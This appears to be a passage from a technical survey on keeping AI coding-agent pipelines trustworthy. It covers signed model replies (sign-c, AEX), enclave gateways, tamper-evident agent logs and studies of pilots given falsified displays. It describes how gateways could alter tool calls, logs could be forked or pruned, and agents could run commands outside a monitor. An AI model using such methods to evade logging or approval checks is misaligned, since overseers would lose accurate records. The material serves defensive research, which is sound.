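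An earlier version of the prototype silently passed 15.0% of the abusive commands, and adding a few rules reduced this to 10.0%. The prototype missed none of a smaller set of 22 attacks that Weng wrote himself. He warns against relying on that result, because an earlier version also caught every one of his own examples while missing common abuses.

These figures measure the analysis of commands, not a complete defence. Weng assumed that every action passes through the mediator and that the operator sees and answers the dialog over a trusted path, but he did not build the mechanisms to ensure either. An agent that could run commands another way could avoid the check, and an agent that could draw over the dialog could hide an accurate description. He also tested the prototype with a simulated attacker instead of a commercial coding agent.

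### Pilots and reactor operators with false readings

Consent Integrity guarantees that the display is accurate, but not that the operator will understand it or notice when a display is wrong. Studies in flight and nuclear simulators have shown people falsified screens, but none of the tampering experiments on AI systems described above did.

In *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues tested 30 airline pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320. Each pilot flew alone in a simulator, first on a practice flight and then on three flights of about 30 minutes, each with a different falsified system. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, but not which systems would be affected or when.

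| Falsified system | False information | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance | A descent path to the far end of the runway | 26 abandoned the landing; 4 corrected their height by eye and landed | The 26 switched to other ways of landing |
| Collision avoidance | Nearby aircraft that didn't exist | Almost all followed the instructions to climb or descend | 15 reduced the system to warnings only; 11 turned it off; 4 left it on |
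| Ground proximity warning | An alarm shortly before landing | 20 abandoned the landing; 10 landed | 12 turned the system off; 8 landed despite the alarm |

In Smith and colleagues' landing test, all 30 pilots realised on the first approach that something was wrong, but many realised it late. Those who abandoned the landing did so at an average height of 930 feet, with just over a minute left before touchdown. Smith and colleagues don't give an overall detection rate.

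The false guidance looked normal on the instruments, and no alarm sounded. Many pilots identified the problem only when they could see the lights beside the runway, whose colours show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. The lights don't depend on the radio signal the attacker had falsified, so they gave the pilots an independent reading. Several pilots said the attack would have been much harder to recognise in poor visibility. An AI operator whose only source is the dashboard similarly lacks an independent reading to check it against.

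False alarms caused a different problem, eventually leading 26 of the 30 pilots to reduce or switch off a system that prevents mid-air collisions. Most pilots worked out that the nearby aircraft weren't real, but the rules require pilots to obey the system, so those who turned it down had first followed an average of 4.5 instructions. In MITRE's terms, the attacker manipulated the pilots' view, and the pilots then gave up part of it themselves. An attacker could similarly use false alerts on an AI dashboard to make an operator mute the channel that would have carried a real one.

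These pilots expected an attack, so they probably did better than an unprepared crew would have, at least at recognising one. But each flew without a second pilot and with unfamiliar controls, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the simulator. Smith and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with several attacks on navigation and flight management during one flight. Pilots identified most of the attacks but missed some.

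The evidence from nuclear power is much thinner. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, studied two licensed operators in a full-scale simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory. The operators faced two types of accident that cause a loss of reactor coolant, each once with true readings and twice with indicators that falsely showed normal conditions. Unrelated faults in between made the pattern harder to guess.

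The reactor core had enough cooling in every scenario. The researchers found no significant difference in plant safety or in how hard the work was, though they had expected false readings to worsen both. In a few scenarios, the operators remarked that something was wrong with the indicators, and in one they joked that it could be a cyber attack. The study gives no detection rate, and a single crew of two is too small a sample for a meaningful one.

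The plant's automatic safety systems also contributed to the good outcome, sometimes acting before the operators did, as Adams (2019) reports in slides on the same study. The operators explained that their job is to follow written procedures and keep the plant safe, and that diagnosis comes later. Adams therefore planned to test whether false readings can lead operators to choose the wrong procedure. That test would be closer to the danger for the payment service, where a false report could lead the operator to approve a return to version 4.1.

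Automatic protection of this kind helps only if it doesn't rely on the falsified readings. The simulated reactor's safety systems could still respond to the accident, whereas Stuxnet fed its recording to the alarm software as well as the screens. For the payment service, a comparable protection would be a rule on the production server that prevents the service from starting with any version of the library older than 4.2. The rule would work even if the dashboard, the log and the approval dialog were all wrong.

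## Proving where a message came from

A version rule on the production server limits the harm a false message can do, but it doesn't help any program recognise one. To recognise a false message, the receiver needs proof of where it came from. The simplest kind of proof identifies the program at the other end of a connection.

### Mutual TLS and workload identity

Mutual TLS works only if the company gives every program its own certificate and keeps other programs from getting it. Workload identity automates this for running programs, which are called workloads. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a common standard for identifying them.

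Under SPIFFE, a small service on each machine hands out the identities. When the test runner asks for one, the service checks facts the program can't easily fake, such as the user account it runs under or the software image it started from. If these match an entry the company has registered, the service gives the test runner a short-lived certificate containing its name and renews it automatically. Nobody has to keep a permanent password in a configuration file, where an intruder could find it.

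This would have stopped the proxy on link 3 that reported a failed test as a pass. The proxy couldn't have presented the test runner's certificate, so the agent software would have refused the connection. The certificate check wouldn't have helped if malicious code had been running inside the test runner, because the local service would still have recognised the program and issued it a certificate.

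As with ordinary TLS, the proof ends at a gateway that decrypts the traffic, so the agent software never sees the provider's certificate. The provider has the same problem identifying the agent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, reports that OpenAI lets enterprise customers configure mutual TLS. But if the company uses a gateway, the certificate on link 2 identifies the gateway, not the coding agent.

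SPIFFE also offers identity tokens, which a program attaches to a request. A token can pass through a gateway, but any gateway that reads the token can reuse it until it expires. Certificates don't have this weakness, since the holder must sign every new handshake with a private key that it never sends.

### Why signing the whole reply fails

To get end-to-end integrity across a gateway, the provider has to sign something that the agent software can check. If the provider signs the whole reply, the signature covers its exact bytes, which even honest gateways change. A gateway might put the version number before the package name or remove some spaces. The tool call still does the same thing, but its hash is different, so the signature no longer matches.

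Luo and colleagues tested how much of a reply to sign, using 439 pairs of original and altered replies from their programming experiments. When the signature covered the raw bytes, legitimate replies failed verification if a gateway reordered even one field. Including the prose in the signature caused every reformatted reply to fail. When the signature left out the tool calls, all the tampering went undetected.

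Encrypting everything between the agent software and the provider would also prevent changes, but the gateway could no longer read the model's name, which it needs to route the request.

One solution, sign-c, signs only c, the part of the reply that the agent software executes. The idea comes from DKIM, an email standard in which the sending server signs selected parts of a message so that the signature can stay valid as the message passes through other mail servers.

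### How sign-c works

sign-c adds a program at each end of the path. A signer runs on the provider's side, in front of the model. (Luo and colleagues call this program a gateway too, but it is separate from the untrusted gateway between links 1 and 2.) A verifier, which they call a shim, runs beside the agent software on the developer's machine.

1. The verifier signs the outgoing request q with its own key, and the signer checks that signature before passing the request to the model.
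2. The model produces its reply, r = (x, c).
3. The signer reduces c to a standard form, κ(c). This contains the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, a field that shows why the model stopped writing. Putting data into a standard form is called canonicalisation.
4. The signer hashes the standard forms of the request and the reply, and combines the hashes with the session number s and the turn number t:

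   b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

5. The signer signs b with the provider's private key and sends the signature σ along with the reply.
6. The gateway forwards both. It may read the reply and reformat it.
7. The verifier works out b again from its own record of the session, turn and request, and from the actions c′ that it received. It releases the tool calls to the agent software only if

   Vrfy_pk(b, σ) = 1 and b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q′)), H(κ(c′))⟩

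Here pk is the provider's public key, and q′ is the verifier's record of the request. Vrfy returns 1 if σ is a valid signature on b. If either condition fails, the verifier rejects the reply before anything runs and reports whether the problem was a changed action, a changed request or a replayed turn.

Suppose that during the security fix, the model installed version 4.1 in turn 3 to reproduce the vulnerability. In turn 9, it asks the agent software to install version 4.2. The table shows what happens to several versions of the software's reply.

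| What the gateway delivers in turn 9 | Comparison with the signed values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same call, with the version before the package name | κ restores the standard order, so the hashes match | Accepted |
| The same call, with "4.2" changed to "4.1" | The hash of the actions differs | Rejected |
| The signed reply from turn 3 | The turn number is 3 instead of 9 | Rejected |
| The same call, with the signature removed | The verifier has no signature to check | Rejected |
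| The same call, with different prose | κ leaves out the prose, so the hashes match | Accepted |

The message in the third row has a genuine signature, but its turn number shows that it is a replay. Including the request's hash in each reply adds further protection by tying the reply to the request that prompted it.

### Keys and stripped signatures

A gateway can't forge a signature without the provider's private key, but it can delete one. If the verifier accepted unsigned replies as normal, the gateway could alter a reply and delete its signature without being detected. The verifier therefore has to know in advance that the provider signs its replies and which public key to use.

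The verifier can't safely get the provider's key or signing policy through the gateway, which could substitute its own key or falsely report that the provider doesn't sign. If the developer's machine can reach the provider directly, the verifier fetches both from the provider's own domain over TLS. If all traffic has to go through the gateway, the developer installs a verifier that already contains them.

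The second option shifts trust to whoever distributes the verifier. A marketplace reseller could give its customers a verifier containing the reseller's own key, and every altered reply would pass verification. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend distributing the verifier with a separate signature and without relying on the gateway.

Even when the verifier has the right key and policy, the gateway can refuse to forward a reply. That stops the work, but the developer will notice.

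### Results and cost

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, altered replies redirected Claude Opus 4.6 in 74.6% of cases without sign-c and in none with it. sign-c also caught all 411 altered replies that Luo and colleagues replayed from their coding experiments. Under attack with sign-c, the agents completed 80.9% of their AgentDojo tasks, compared with 87.2% with no attack and no defence. The drop may be because rejecting an altered reply keeps the agent safe but doesn't recover the original.

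The verifier didn't reject any of 694 honest AgentDojo replies. If those replies are representative, the true rate of false rejections is probably below about 0.4%. But the gateway in these tests only reordered fields and changed spacing. Gateways also commonly reassemble streamed replies and convert them between providers' formats, and the experiments covered neither. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a company that relies on format conversion.

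sign-c added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, including optional encryption of the message body. Luo and colleagues report this as 0.0167% of the time the model took to respond. The percentage is so small partly because the model was slow, with a median of 17.8 seconds. For a call that takes one second, the same work would add about 0.3%, which is still too little for a developer to notice.

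### What sign-c leaves unsigned

sign-c doesn't protect the prose, although the operator relies on it. Suppose the model installs version 4.2 and writes, "One test still fails, so don't merge yet." A gateway could replace this with "All tests pass" without touching the tool call. The verifier would accept the reply, and the operator would lose a warning that the model had given her.

Token counts and the fields that identify the model are also unsigned. A gateway can still inflate the bill by overstating the token counts. The verifier would notice if the gateway sent the request to a different provider, because the key would be wrong. But if a provider used one key for all its models, the signature alone might not reveal a switch to a cheaper model from the same provider.

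It is also unclear how much of a request the signature covers. Luo and colleagues define κ by listing the parts of a reply, such as tool calls and the finish reason, but a request also contains source files, instructions and test results. The optional encryption layer would protect the whole body. Without it, a company would need to know what κ(q) includes before relying on sign-c to protect a test result on its way to the model. Agents that run code directly from the model's prose would need a wider definition of κ.

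In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes putting the complete reply, including the prose, into a standard form and signing a hash of it together with a hash of the request. The client chooses how much of the request to include and can list fields it left out, so that a gateway can't add them unnoticed. In Wu and colleagues' market study, three gateways had unusually high token counts. A signed request hash from the provider would have shown whether they had added instructions or only inflated the count.

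Many replies arrive as a stream of small pieces, called chunks. AEX links their hashes in a chain:

chain(i) = H(chain(i−1) ‖ h(i))

Here h(i) is a hash of chunk i together with its position, ‖ joins two strings, and the chain starts from the hash of the request. Removing, adding or reordering a chunk changes the final value. If the stream ends early, the client doesn't get the signature that comes with the last chunk.

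Signing everything means someone must account for even legitimate reformatting. In AEX, a gateway that joins chunks or removes personal data must sign a receipt linking the old version to the new one, and the client must already trust that gateway to make such changes. sign-c needs no receipts for reformatting, but it gives no evidence about anything outside the tool calls. Guan tested AEX with a prototype in a local simulation, not with a commercial provider.

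### Whether providers sign their replies

Both proposals need the provider to sign, but no major provider appears to do so yet in a form that customers can check. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI for a survey dated September 2026. Anthropic and Google attach signatures to some of their models' output. OpenAI checks that tool calls have the right structure but doesn't sign them, and Amazon logs calls without signing each one.

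Unlike sign-c, the signatures from Anthropic and Google let the provider confirm that its model's earlier reasoning has come back intact. The customer's software returns them with its next request, and the provider checks them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing, including one for a tool call. But the agent software can't verify these signatures. A malicious gateway handles traffic in both directions, so it could change a tool call on the way to the agent software and restore the original before the provider checks it.

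Ansari rates signing tool calls as "currently deployable", but that rating refers to the technology Anthropic and Google already use. Signatures that other parties can verify would need further specification. A second reviewer rated this mechanism more cautiously.

Other sources also suggest that replies come without proof of their origin. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) assumes that replies carry no verifiable statement of what produced them, and proposes a signature that names the provider and the model. It is one person's draft for an internet standard, and nobody has adopted it. On OpenAI's user forum, the poster of *Feature request* asks for a way to prove that OpenAI returned a particular output, and the poster of *Feature Request* asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply so that relays can't change it. These posts show that some customers want signatures,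 but they aren't statements from either company. Providers other than Ansari's four may do things differently.

### AEGIS and the enclave in the gateway

A company that can't wait for its provider could instead secure the gateway by running it in an enclave, a part of a processor whose memory even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change. When a program starts in an enclave, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the exact software image. A remote attestation is a statement of that measurement signed with a hardware-protected key, which lets a distant client check which code is running.

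Xie and colleagues used this to build AEGIS, a gateway whose own administrator can't read or change the messages. Only the code that carries messages runs in an enclave, while the rest of the gateway handles keys, accounts and billing outside it.

1. The gateway's administrator publishes the source code, the build instructions and the measurement they produce, then signs these and enters them in a public log.
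2. The customer, or her coding agent, reads the code and builds it again. If the result has the published measurement, a small program on her machine, the sidecar, saves that value.
3. At the start of a session, the sidecar sends the enclave a random number.
4. The enclave returns an attestation containing its measurement, the random number, and a hash of the TLS certificate for its end of the connection.
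5. The sidecar verifies the hardware's signature and compares all three values with what it expects. The measurement shows which code is running, and the random number shows that the attestation is new. The certificate's hash shows that the connection ends inside that enclave and not elsewhere on the machine.
6. If every check succeeds, the sidecar sends the request. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
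7. The enclave forwards the request to the provider unchanged and returns the reply in the same way.

The sidecar checks the enclave before any source file or password leaves the customer's machine. Xie and colleagues contrast this with earlier enclave gateways that customers can verify only after sending a request. By then, an unprotected machine could already have copied its contents.

AEGIS also protects each chunk of a reply as it arrives. A coding agent may start acting on a tool call before the reply is complete, and a signature at the end would be too late to stop it.

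The administrator can't redirect messages either. The ordinary part of the gateway can choose a provider by name from a fixed list, but the addresses are built into the measured code. Xie and colleagues tried the known ways a malicious gateway can alter tool calls or copy secrets, and all of them worked on an ordinary gateway but none worked on AEGIS. The tests confirm that the design removes the administrator's access, although the system's own designers ran them.

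AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding code took 3.7 milliseconds when run as an ordinary program, so the enclave and its checks accounted for about 2 milliseconds. Large requests take longer because the gateway has to encrypt and copy every byte across the enclave's boundary. The median was 52 milliseconds for 1 megabyte and 183 milliseconds for 4 megabytes. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds.

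### Code that a customer can read

Attestation identifies code but doesn't show that the code is harmless. If the gateway's administrator wrote a program that weakened every input check and loaded it into an enclave, the hardware would produce a valid attestation for it. The sidecar would reject that program only because its measurement didn't match the one the customer had saved.

The protection is therefore limited by how well the customer reads the source code, so Xie and colleagues kept the message-carrying code to 851 lines. On a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. The customer also depends on shared components outside those lines, including the toolkit that runs the enclave and the software that builds the image.

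In a test of whether coding agents could review the code, Claude Code found all ten planted faults and Codex found eight. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. One of the faults Codex missed let the untrusted machine control which model the request named. The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that an agent would find a fault that a skilled author had tried to hide.

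The code is short partly because AEGIS does less than many gateways. It doesn't convert between formats, remove personal data or rewrite anything else. A company that uses its gateway for these jobs would have to do them elsewhere or put more code inside the enclave, which would make the code harder to check.

AEGIS protects messages only as far as the next service. One of the three services in the live tests, OpenRouter, is itself a gateway. Protecting messages across a chain of gateways would require an enclave at each one, with each enclave checking the next. Xie and colleagues leave that for future work.

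sign-c also needs the provider to sign but doesn't need the gateway's cooperation, while AEGIS works with any provider as long as the gateway's administrator installs it. An anonymous reseller who makes money by altering or copying messages has no reason to install AEGIS. A company that runs its own gateway does, because AEGIS would protect the messages of the company's developers from a dishonest administrator or an intruder on the gateway's machine.

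### Signing the route and the bill

A gateway also decides which provider and model answer a request and how much the customer pays, and its own records are often the only evidence of these decisions. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) puts them inside an enclave as well.

Before sending a request, the client sets out a contract that lists the permitted routes, the routes the gateway may try first, the failures that allow the gateway to switch routes, the maximum number of attempts, and the prices. A route includes the provider, model, account and server address.

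Suppose the payment company's contract requires the gateway to try strong model A first and allows cheaper model B only if A times out. The client accepts B's answer if A timed out, but rejects it if the gateway called B without trying A first, even though B is on the list of permitted models.

When the reply ends, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the tokens that the provider counted, the charge, and a hash of the complete reply. The client checks the charge with the formula

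charge = [p_in × (n_in − n_cached) + p_cached × n_cached + p_out × n_out] / 1,000,000

where each n is a number of tokens and each p is a price per million. The input total, n_in, includes the cached tokens, which usually cost less. For example, a request might have 20,000 input tokens, of which 15,000 are cached, and 1,000 output tokens. At prices of $5, $0.50 and $25, the charge is 5.75 cents. The gateway can't add tokens to the bill, because the enclave reads the count from the provider's reply.

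The record also protects against replay. The client keeps the details of each open request and marks the request as finished when it accepts a record, so an old record can't confirm a new request or the same request twice. A reply without a valid record remains unconfirmed. Wang and Tian recommend that software wait for confirmation before taking any irreversible action that depends on the complete result.

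In tests with one request at a time, the system added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile compared with an ordinary gateway. Wang and Tian measured this on a single computer without an enclave, so it isn't comparable with the 5.7 milliseconds for AEGIS. They also ran the system in an Amazon enclave, where it completed 30 live requests. Each request had only one permitted route, so the live trial didn't test switching between models. They tested switching with simulated providers and failures. When they removed a failed first attempt from a record, the client rejected the record.

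Wang and Tian's enclave interprets contracts, builds requests for different providers and calculates charges, so a customer has much more to examine than in AEGIS, but the company can change its routes and prices without rebuilding the enclave's code. The signed records can also reveal something about the messages, because someone who has a record and suspects that the request was one of two texts can hash both and see which one matches.

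### Physical attacks on enclaves

Both enclave designs assume that secrets held in the hardware do not leak, and neither covers physical attacks. Three attacks published in late 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, cast doubt on that assumption for some processors. Each uses a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

WireTap recovered secret keys from Intel servers by observing encrypted memory traffic, and TEE.fail did the same on newer Intel and AMD servers. In some cases, the keys included those that sign attestations. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Battering RAM used a roughly $50 device to redirect memory accesses on Intel and AMD servers.

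An attacker with an attestation key could run a gateway that alters tool calls and sign a statement that the gateway is running AEGIS. The sidecar would find the right measurement, random number and certificate, and would send the request. Reading AEGIS's source code wouldn't help the customer, because different code would be handling her messages.

The risk depends on who has physical access to the machine. Xie and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, as did Wang and Tian, and none of the three attacks targeted these. Someone who rents a server from Amazon also can't normally attach a device to it, but the customer has to trust Amazon to control its data centres and sign attestations honestly. If a gateway's administrator used enclaves on her own Intel or AMD server, she would have physical access to the machine even though the enclaves are supposed to keep her out. A customer should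 therefore ask where the enclave runs as well as what code it contains.

### What each method protects

The table applies these methods to the six links of the security fix. It assumes that the programs at both ends are sound and, for enclaves, that the hardware is too.

| Method | Links 1 and 2, across the gateway | Link 3, tools | Link 4, other agents | Link 5, logs | Link 6, dashboard and approvals |
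|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS with workload identity | Each link separately, but not against the gateway | Yes, if the connection is direct | Yes, if the connection is direct | As far as the log collector | As far as the dashboard's server |
| sign-c | Tool calls and finish reason; at least part of the request | No | No | No | No |
| AEX | Whole reply; parts of the request that the client selects | No | No | No | No |
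| AEGIS | Whole request and reply | No | No | No | No |
| Gateway-path provenance | Request, whole reply, route and charge | No | No | No | No |

The four methods designed for gateways don't cover links 3 to 6, but the company usually runs the programs at both ends of those links, so it can add signatures without asking a provider or a gateway's administrator. The test runner, for example, could sign each result along with the request number. If the agent software and the log collector kept the signature, the dashboard's server could check the result against it later. If the log collector had changed "211 passed, 1 failed" to "212 tests passed", the signature would no longer match. Signatures can't reveal that the collector has deleted an entry, however, unless the dashboard has a way to tell that one was due.

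### Authentic messages can still be false

A signature on a test result shows that the test runner produced it, but the result may still not answer the operator's question. Suppose a configuration error makes the test runner test yesterday's copy of the payment service. All 212 tests pass, and the runner signs the result along with today's request number. The message has integrity, provenance and freshness, but it doesn't show that the new patch works. Including a hash of the tested code in the signed result would expose this mistake, but not a test that checks the wrong thing.

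Protection on one link can also certify false information from another. If link 3 is unprotected and an attacker changes the test result there, the verifier in sign-c signs a request containing the false result, and AEGIS would deliver it to the model unchanged.

Guan states that a valid AEX signature doesn't prove that an output is true, that there were no hidden instructions, or that a particular model produced it. If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that this signer made the claim. Wang and Tian's method likewise confirms which model the enclave requested, but not which one the provider ran. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model could sign every reply and pass every check.

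## Detecting false records and false readings

An attacker who can't forge signed log entries may still be able to delete them. A company can detect deletions if it links the entries together and keeps evidence of the log's state where the attacker can't reach it. A log built this way is called tamper-evident because a verifier can detect later changes to its entries.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends audit logs as the basis for detecting and investigating attacks on AI systems, but it also lists telemetry tampering among those attacks. Its approach therefore needs logs that an intruder can't rewrite without being detected.

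### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. Write e1, e2 and e3 for the text of three entries and ‖ for joining two strings:

h1 = H(e1)
h2 = H(h1 ‖ e2)
h3 = H(h2 ‖ e3)

Suppose a maintenance agent rolls the payment service back to the vulnerable version 4.1 of its library. The log collector records this in three entries and sends the hash h3 to an auditor's machine, which the collector's administrator can't access. An attacker then takes over the collector and changes "4.1" to "4.2" in the second entry. The hashes in this table are shortened and invented.

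| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the attack | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintenance agent starts work | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent installs version 4.1 | 05ba | Agent installs version 4.2 | e9d3 |
| 3 | Payment service restarts | b847 | Unchanged | 26f0 |

If the attacker changes only the text, anyone who recomputes the chain will get e9d3 where the log has 05ba. A more careful attacker also replaces the second and third hashes. The log is then consistent, so someone who has only the log can't detect the change. But the auditor still has b847, and the altered log ends in 26f0, so she knows someone has changed it.

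She can't tell from this which entry changed or what it used to contain. If she had also kept h1, it would still match, which would narrow the change to entry 2 or 3. To recover the original text, the company needs an outside copy of the log as well as the hash. But one short hash is enough to check a log of any length, so the collector can send a new one often.

### Forward integrity

The collector may lose its connection to the auditor, and an attacker could break in before the connection is restored. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this problem in 1997 with a property called forward integrity. A log has forward integrity if an attacker who takes over the logging machine can't change entries from before the break-in without being detected.

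Their method attaches a code to each entry that only someone with a secret key can compute. The machine starts with key K1, and the verifier keeps a copy of K1 elsewhere. At the end of each period, the machine computes the next key with a one-way function F and erases the old key:

K(j+1) = F(K(j))

An attacker who breaks in during period 5 finds K5 on the machine. She can compute K6 and every later key, but she can't work backwards to K4, so she can't produce valid codes for altered entries from periods 1 to 4. The verifier can check all the periods because he can compute every key from K1.

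The protection depends on the machine erasing its old keys, so a forgotten memory backup containing them could defeat it. Codes on individual entries also don't reveal whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log, so later designs protect the log as a whole as well.

### Merkle trees

To check one old entry against the last hash of a chain, a verifier has to recompute every step in between. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. With four entries, the logging machine hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the two pairs together:

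h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)
h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to check entry 2. The company gives her the entry, h1 and h34. She computes h2 from the entry, then h12, then the root, and compares the result with her copy. She needs two extra hashes for a log of four entries, seven for a log of 100 and 20 for a log of a million. She doesn't need to see the other entries, which may contain source code or customers' data.

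### What a tamper-evident log misses

These methods detect changes made to an entry after the machine has recorded it, but not entries that were already false when the machine wrote them. If a proxy on link 3 changes a failed test to "212 tests passed", the agent software logs the false result, and the hash chain then protects it from alteration.

They also can't detect an event that nobody logged. If an agent runs a command through a route the recorder doesn't monitor, the chain has no entry for it and no gap to show that one is missing.

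Finally, an attacker may rewrite recent entries before the collector next copies its latest hash to an outside system. If the collector sends the hash every ten minutes, an intruder who controls it has up to ten minutes to do this. More frequent copies shorten this window, and forward integrity protects entries from periods that ended before the break-in. Neither measure stops the intruder from writing false entries after the break-in.

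### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined hash chains and Merkle trees in a log designed for AI agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information about it:

- the action that the model proposed
- the safety rules that evaluated the action, and their verdicts
- any human approval, including the prompt that the person saw
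- the exact command that ran
- its effects
- the sources and earlier tool results that the agent relied on
- the versions of the agent and its tools
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one, and the authority it gave

The approval record could help expose a misleading dialog, because an investigator can compare the prompt the operator saw with the command that ran. The record of the proposed action is less useful against a malicious gateway, because a recorder on the developer's machine receives only the altered tool call, so the recorded proposal matches the command that ran.

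The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups them into batches called epochs, with 100 events in each epoch in the main tests. It builds a Merkle tree for each epoch and combines the tree's root M(t) with the result from the previous epoch:

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

It then publishes the 32-byte value R(t) on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep and no single company can rewrite. The company keeps the events themselves. It can encrypt each one separately and give an auditor the keys to only the events she is investigating.

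Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the log with four attacks, each at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. In a fork, the attacker produces a second version of the log that is consistent from beginning to end.

| Attack | Detected with a hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With public copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
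| Change the order of events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final event because no later event contained its hash. There were no false alarms.

The results for forks matter most. In the other tests, the attacker evidently left the surrounding hashes unchanged, since a later event's hash exposed the change. An intruder who controlled the machine could recompute those hashes, as in the example with three entries, and create a fork, which is a consistent second version of the record. The recorder detected no forks without an outside copy. The 100% detection rates for Merkle trees alone therefore apply only to an attacker who can't rebuild the tree.

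The recorder adds little overhead. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for ordinary logging. The paper describes the full 48 microseconds as added time, but the difference is about 27. Each event took 512 bytes instead of 272, so a million events would need about half a gigabyte. Roughly one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing an epoch and signing the public copy. A company could do that work in the background. Most of these measurements used simulated activity, and the check on real coding sessions covered only 38 events.

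The cost of the public copies depends on how often and where the company publishes them. This table shows the cost for 100,000 events at one event per second.

| Events per epoch | Time between copies | Cost on a low-cost network built on Ethereum | Cost on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

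Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network but assumed the fees, which can change a great deal.

Many companies wouldn't need a blockchain. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is sufficient for internal audits. For two organisations, agreeing in advance on a timestamping service or a shared public log may also be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A blockchain is most useful when organisations in a dispute have no third party they both trust. The researchers didn't test their system against these alternatives.

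The researchers say that the recorder doesn't guarantee a complete log. If someone suppresses an event before it enters the chain, the remaining log shows no sign of it. A dishonest company could also delay its public copies to give itself more time to change recent entries, so somebody has to check that the copies arrive on schedule. The recorder would be harder to bypass if the program that handles tool calls ran in an enclave, but the researchers leave that for future work.

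The structured fields also made investigations easier. In one simulated incident, a text search of ordinary logs for the safety rule that had evaluated an action returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the structured field returned only the relevant record. This comparison overstates the recorder's advantage, since a company with a mature logging system would have something better than a text search.

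### Comparing events sent and received

A company can find some missing events by comparing records from both ends of a link. Suppose the agent software numbers every event it sends to the log collector and signs the number along with the event. After an hour it has sent 340 events, but the collector has only 338, with numbers 187 and 188 missing. An attacker can't hide the gap by renumbering the later events, because their signatures would no longer match.

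If the last two events are missing, the company can't tell from the numbers alone. The agent software therefore also needs to send its running total at regular intervals, preferably by another route. The company can then distinguish an idle agent from one whose reports aren't arriving. When it compares the total with the events it has received, it has to allow for events still on their way.

This check assumes that the agent software reports everything it does. To find unreported actions, the company needs a record from another component. For example, the test runner's record might list 57 test runs while the agent's log lists 56.

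Network traffic can also serve as an independent record. *ShieldNet* (2026) looks for malicious tools, which can return an ordinary result while doing something harmful in the background. Detectors that examined only the tools' inputs and outputs and scanners that inspected the tools without running them both performed poorly. A model trained on the tools' network traffic did better than these, and better than conventional network monitors, one of which missed attacks while another flagged too many harmless tools. A second source of evidence is therefore useful only if the company knows what normal activity looks like there.

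The same comparison could reveal an altered reply from a model. If the company has its own account with a provider that logs replies, it can fetch the log without going through the gateway and compare each tool call in it with the one its agent software received. The company would usually do this after the call had run, so it would help to investigate an attack but wouldn't prevent it.

### When false readings agree

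Comparing readings reveals false ones only if the attacker can't change all of them together. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved this for a standard check that power companies use.

A control centre can't observe the whole grid directly, so it estimates the grid's state from meter readings. In a simplified model of the grid, the readings are

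z = Hx + e

Here z is a list of m readings, and x is a list of the n quantities that the control centre wants to know. The matrix H (not the hash function from earlier) gives the effect of each quantity on each reading, and e contains small measurement errors. The software calculates the best estimate of x as

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. Hx̂ is then the set of readings that the estimate predicts. If the actual readings are too far from the predicted ones, at least one meter is probably wrong, so the software raises an alarm when

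‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ

The left side, called the residual, is the overall size of the differences, and τ is the largest residual the control centre will accept.

Now suppose an attacker adds false values a to the readings and chooses them so that a = Hc, where c is any list of errors she likes. Putting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c. The new residual is the size of

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

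which is the same as before. If the true readings passed the check, the false ones will too, although every estimate is now wrong by the amount the attacker chose.

For example, suppose the agent software, the gateway and the provider each count the requests made with the company's key in one hour, and the true number is 100. H is a column of three ones because there is only one unknown quantity and it affects all three readings equally. If the counters have equal weight, the best estimate is the average of the three readings. The alarm threshold is 5.

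| Readings | Estimate | Differences from the estimate | Residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
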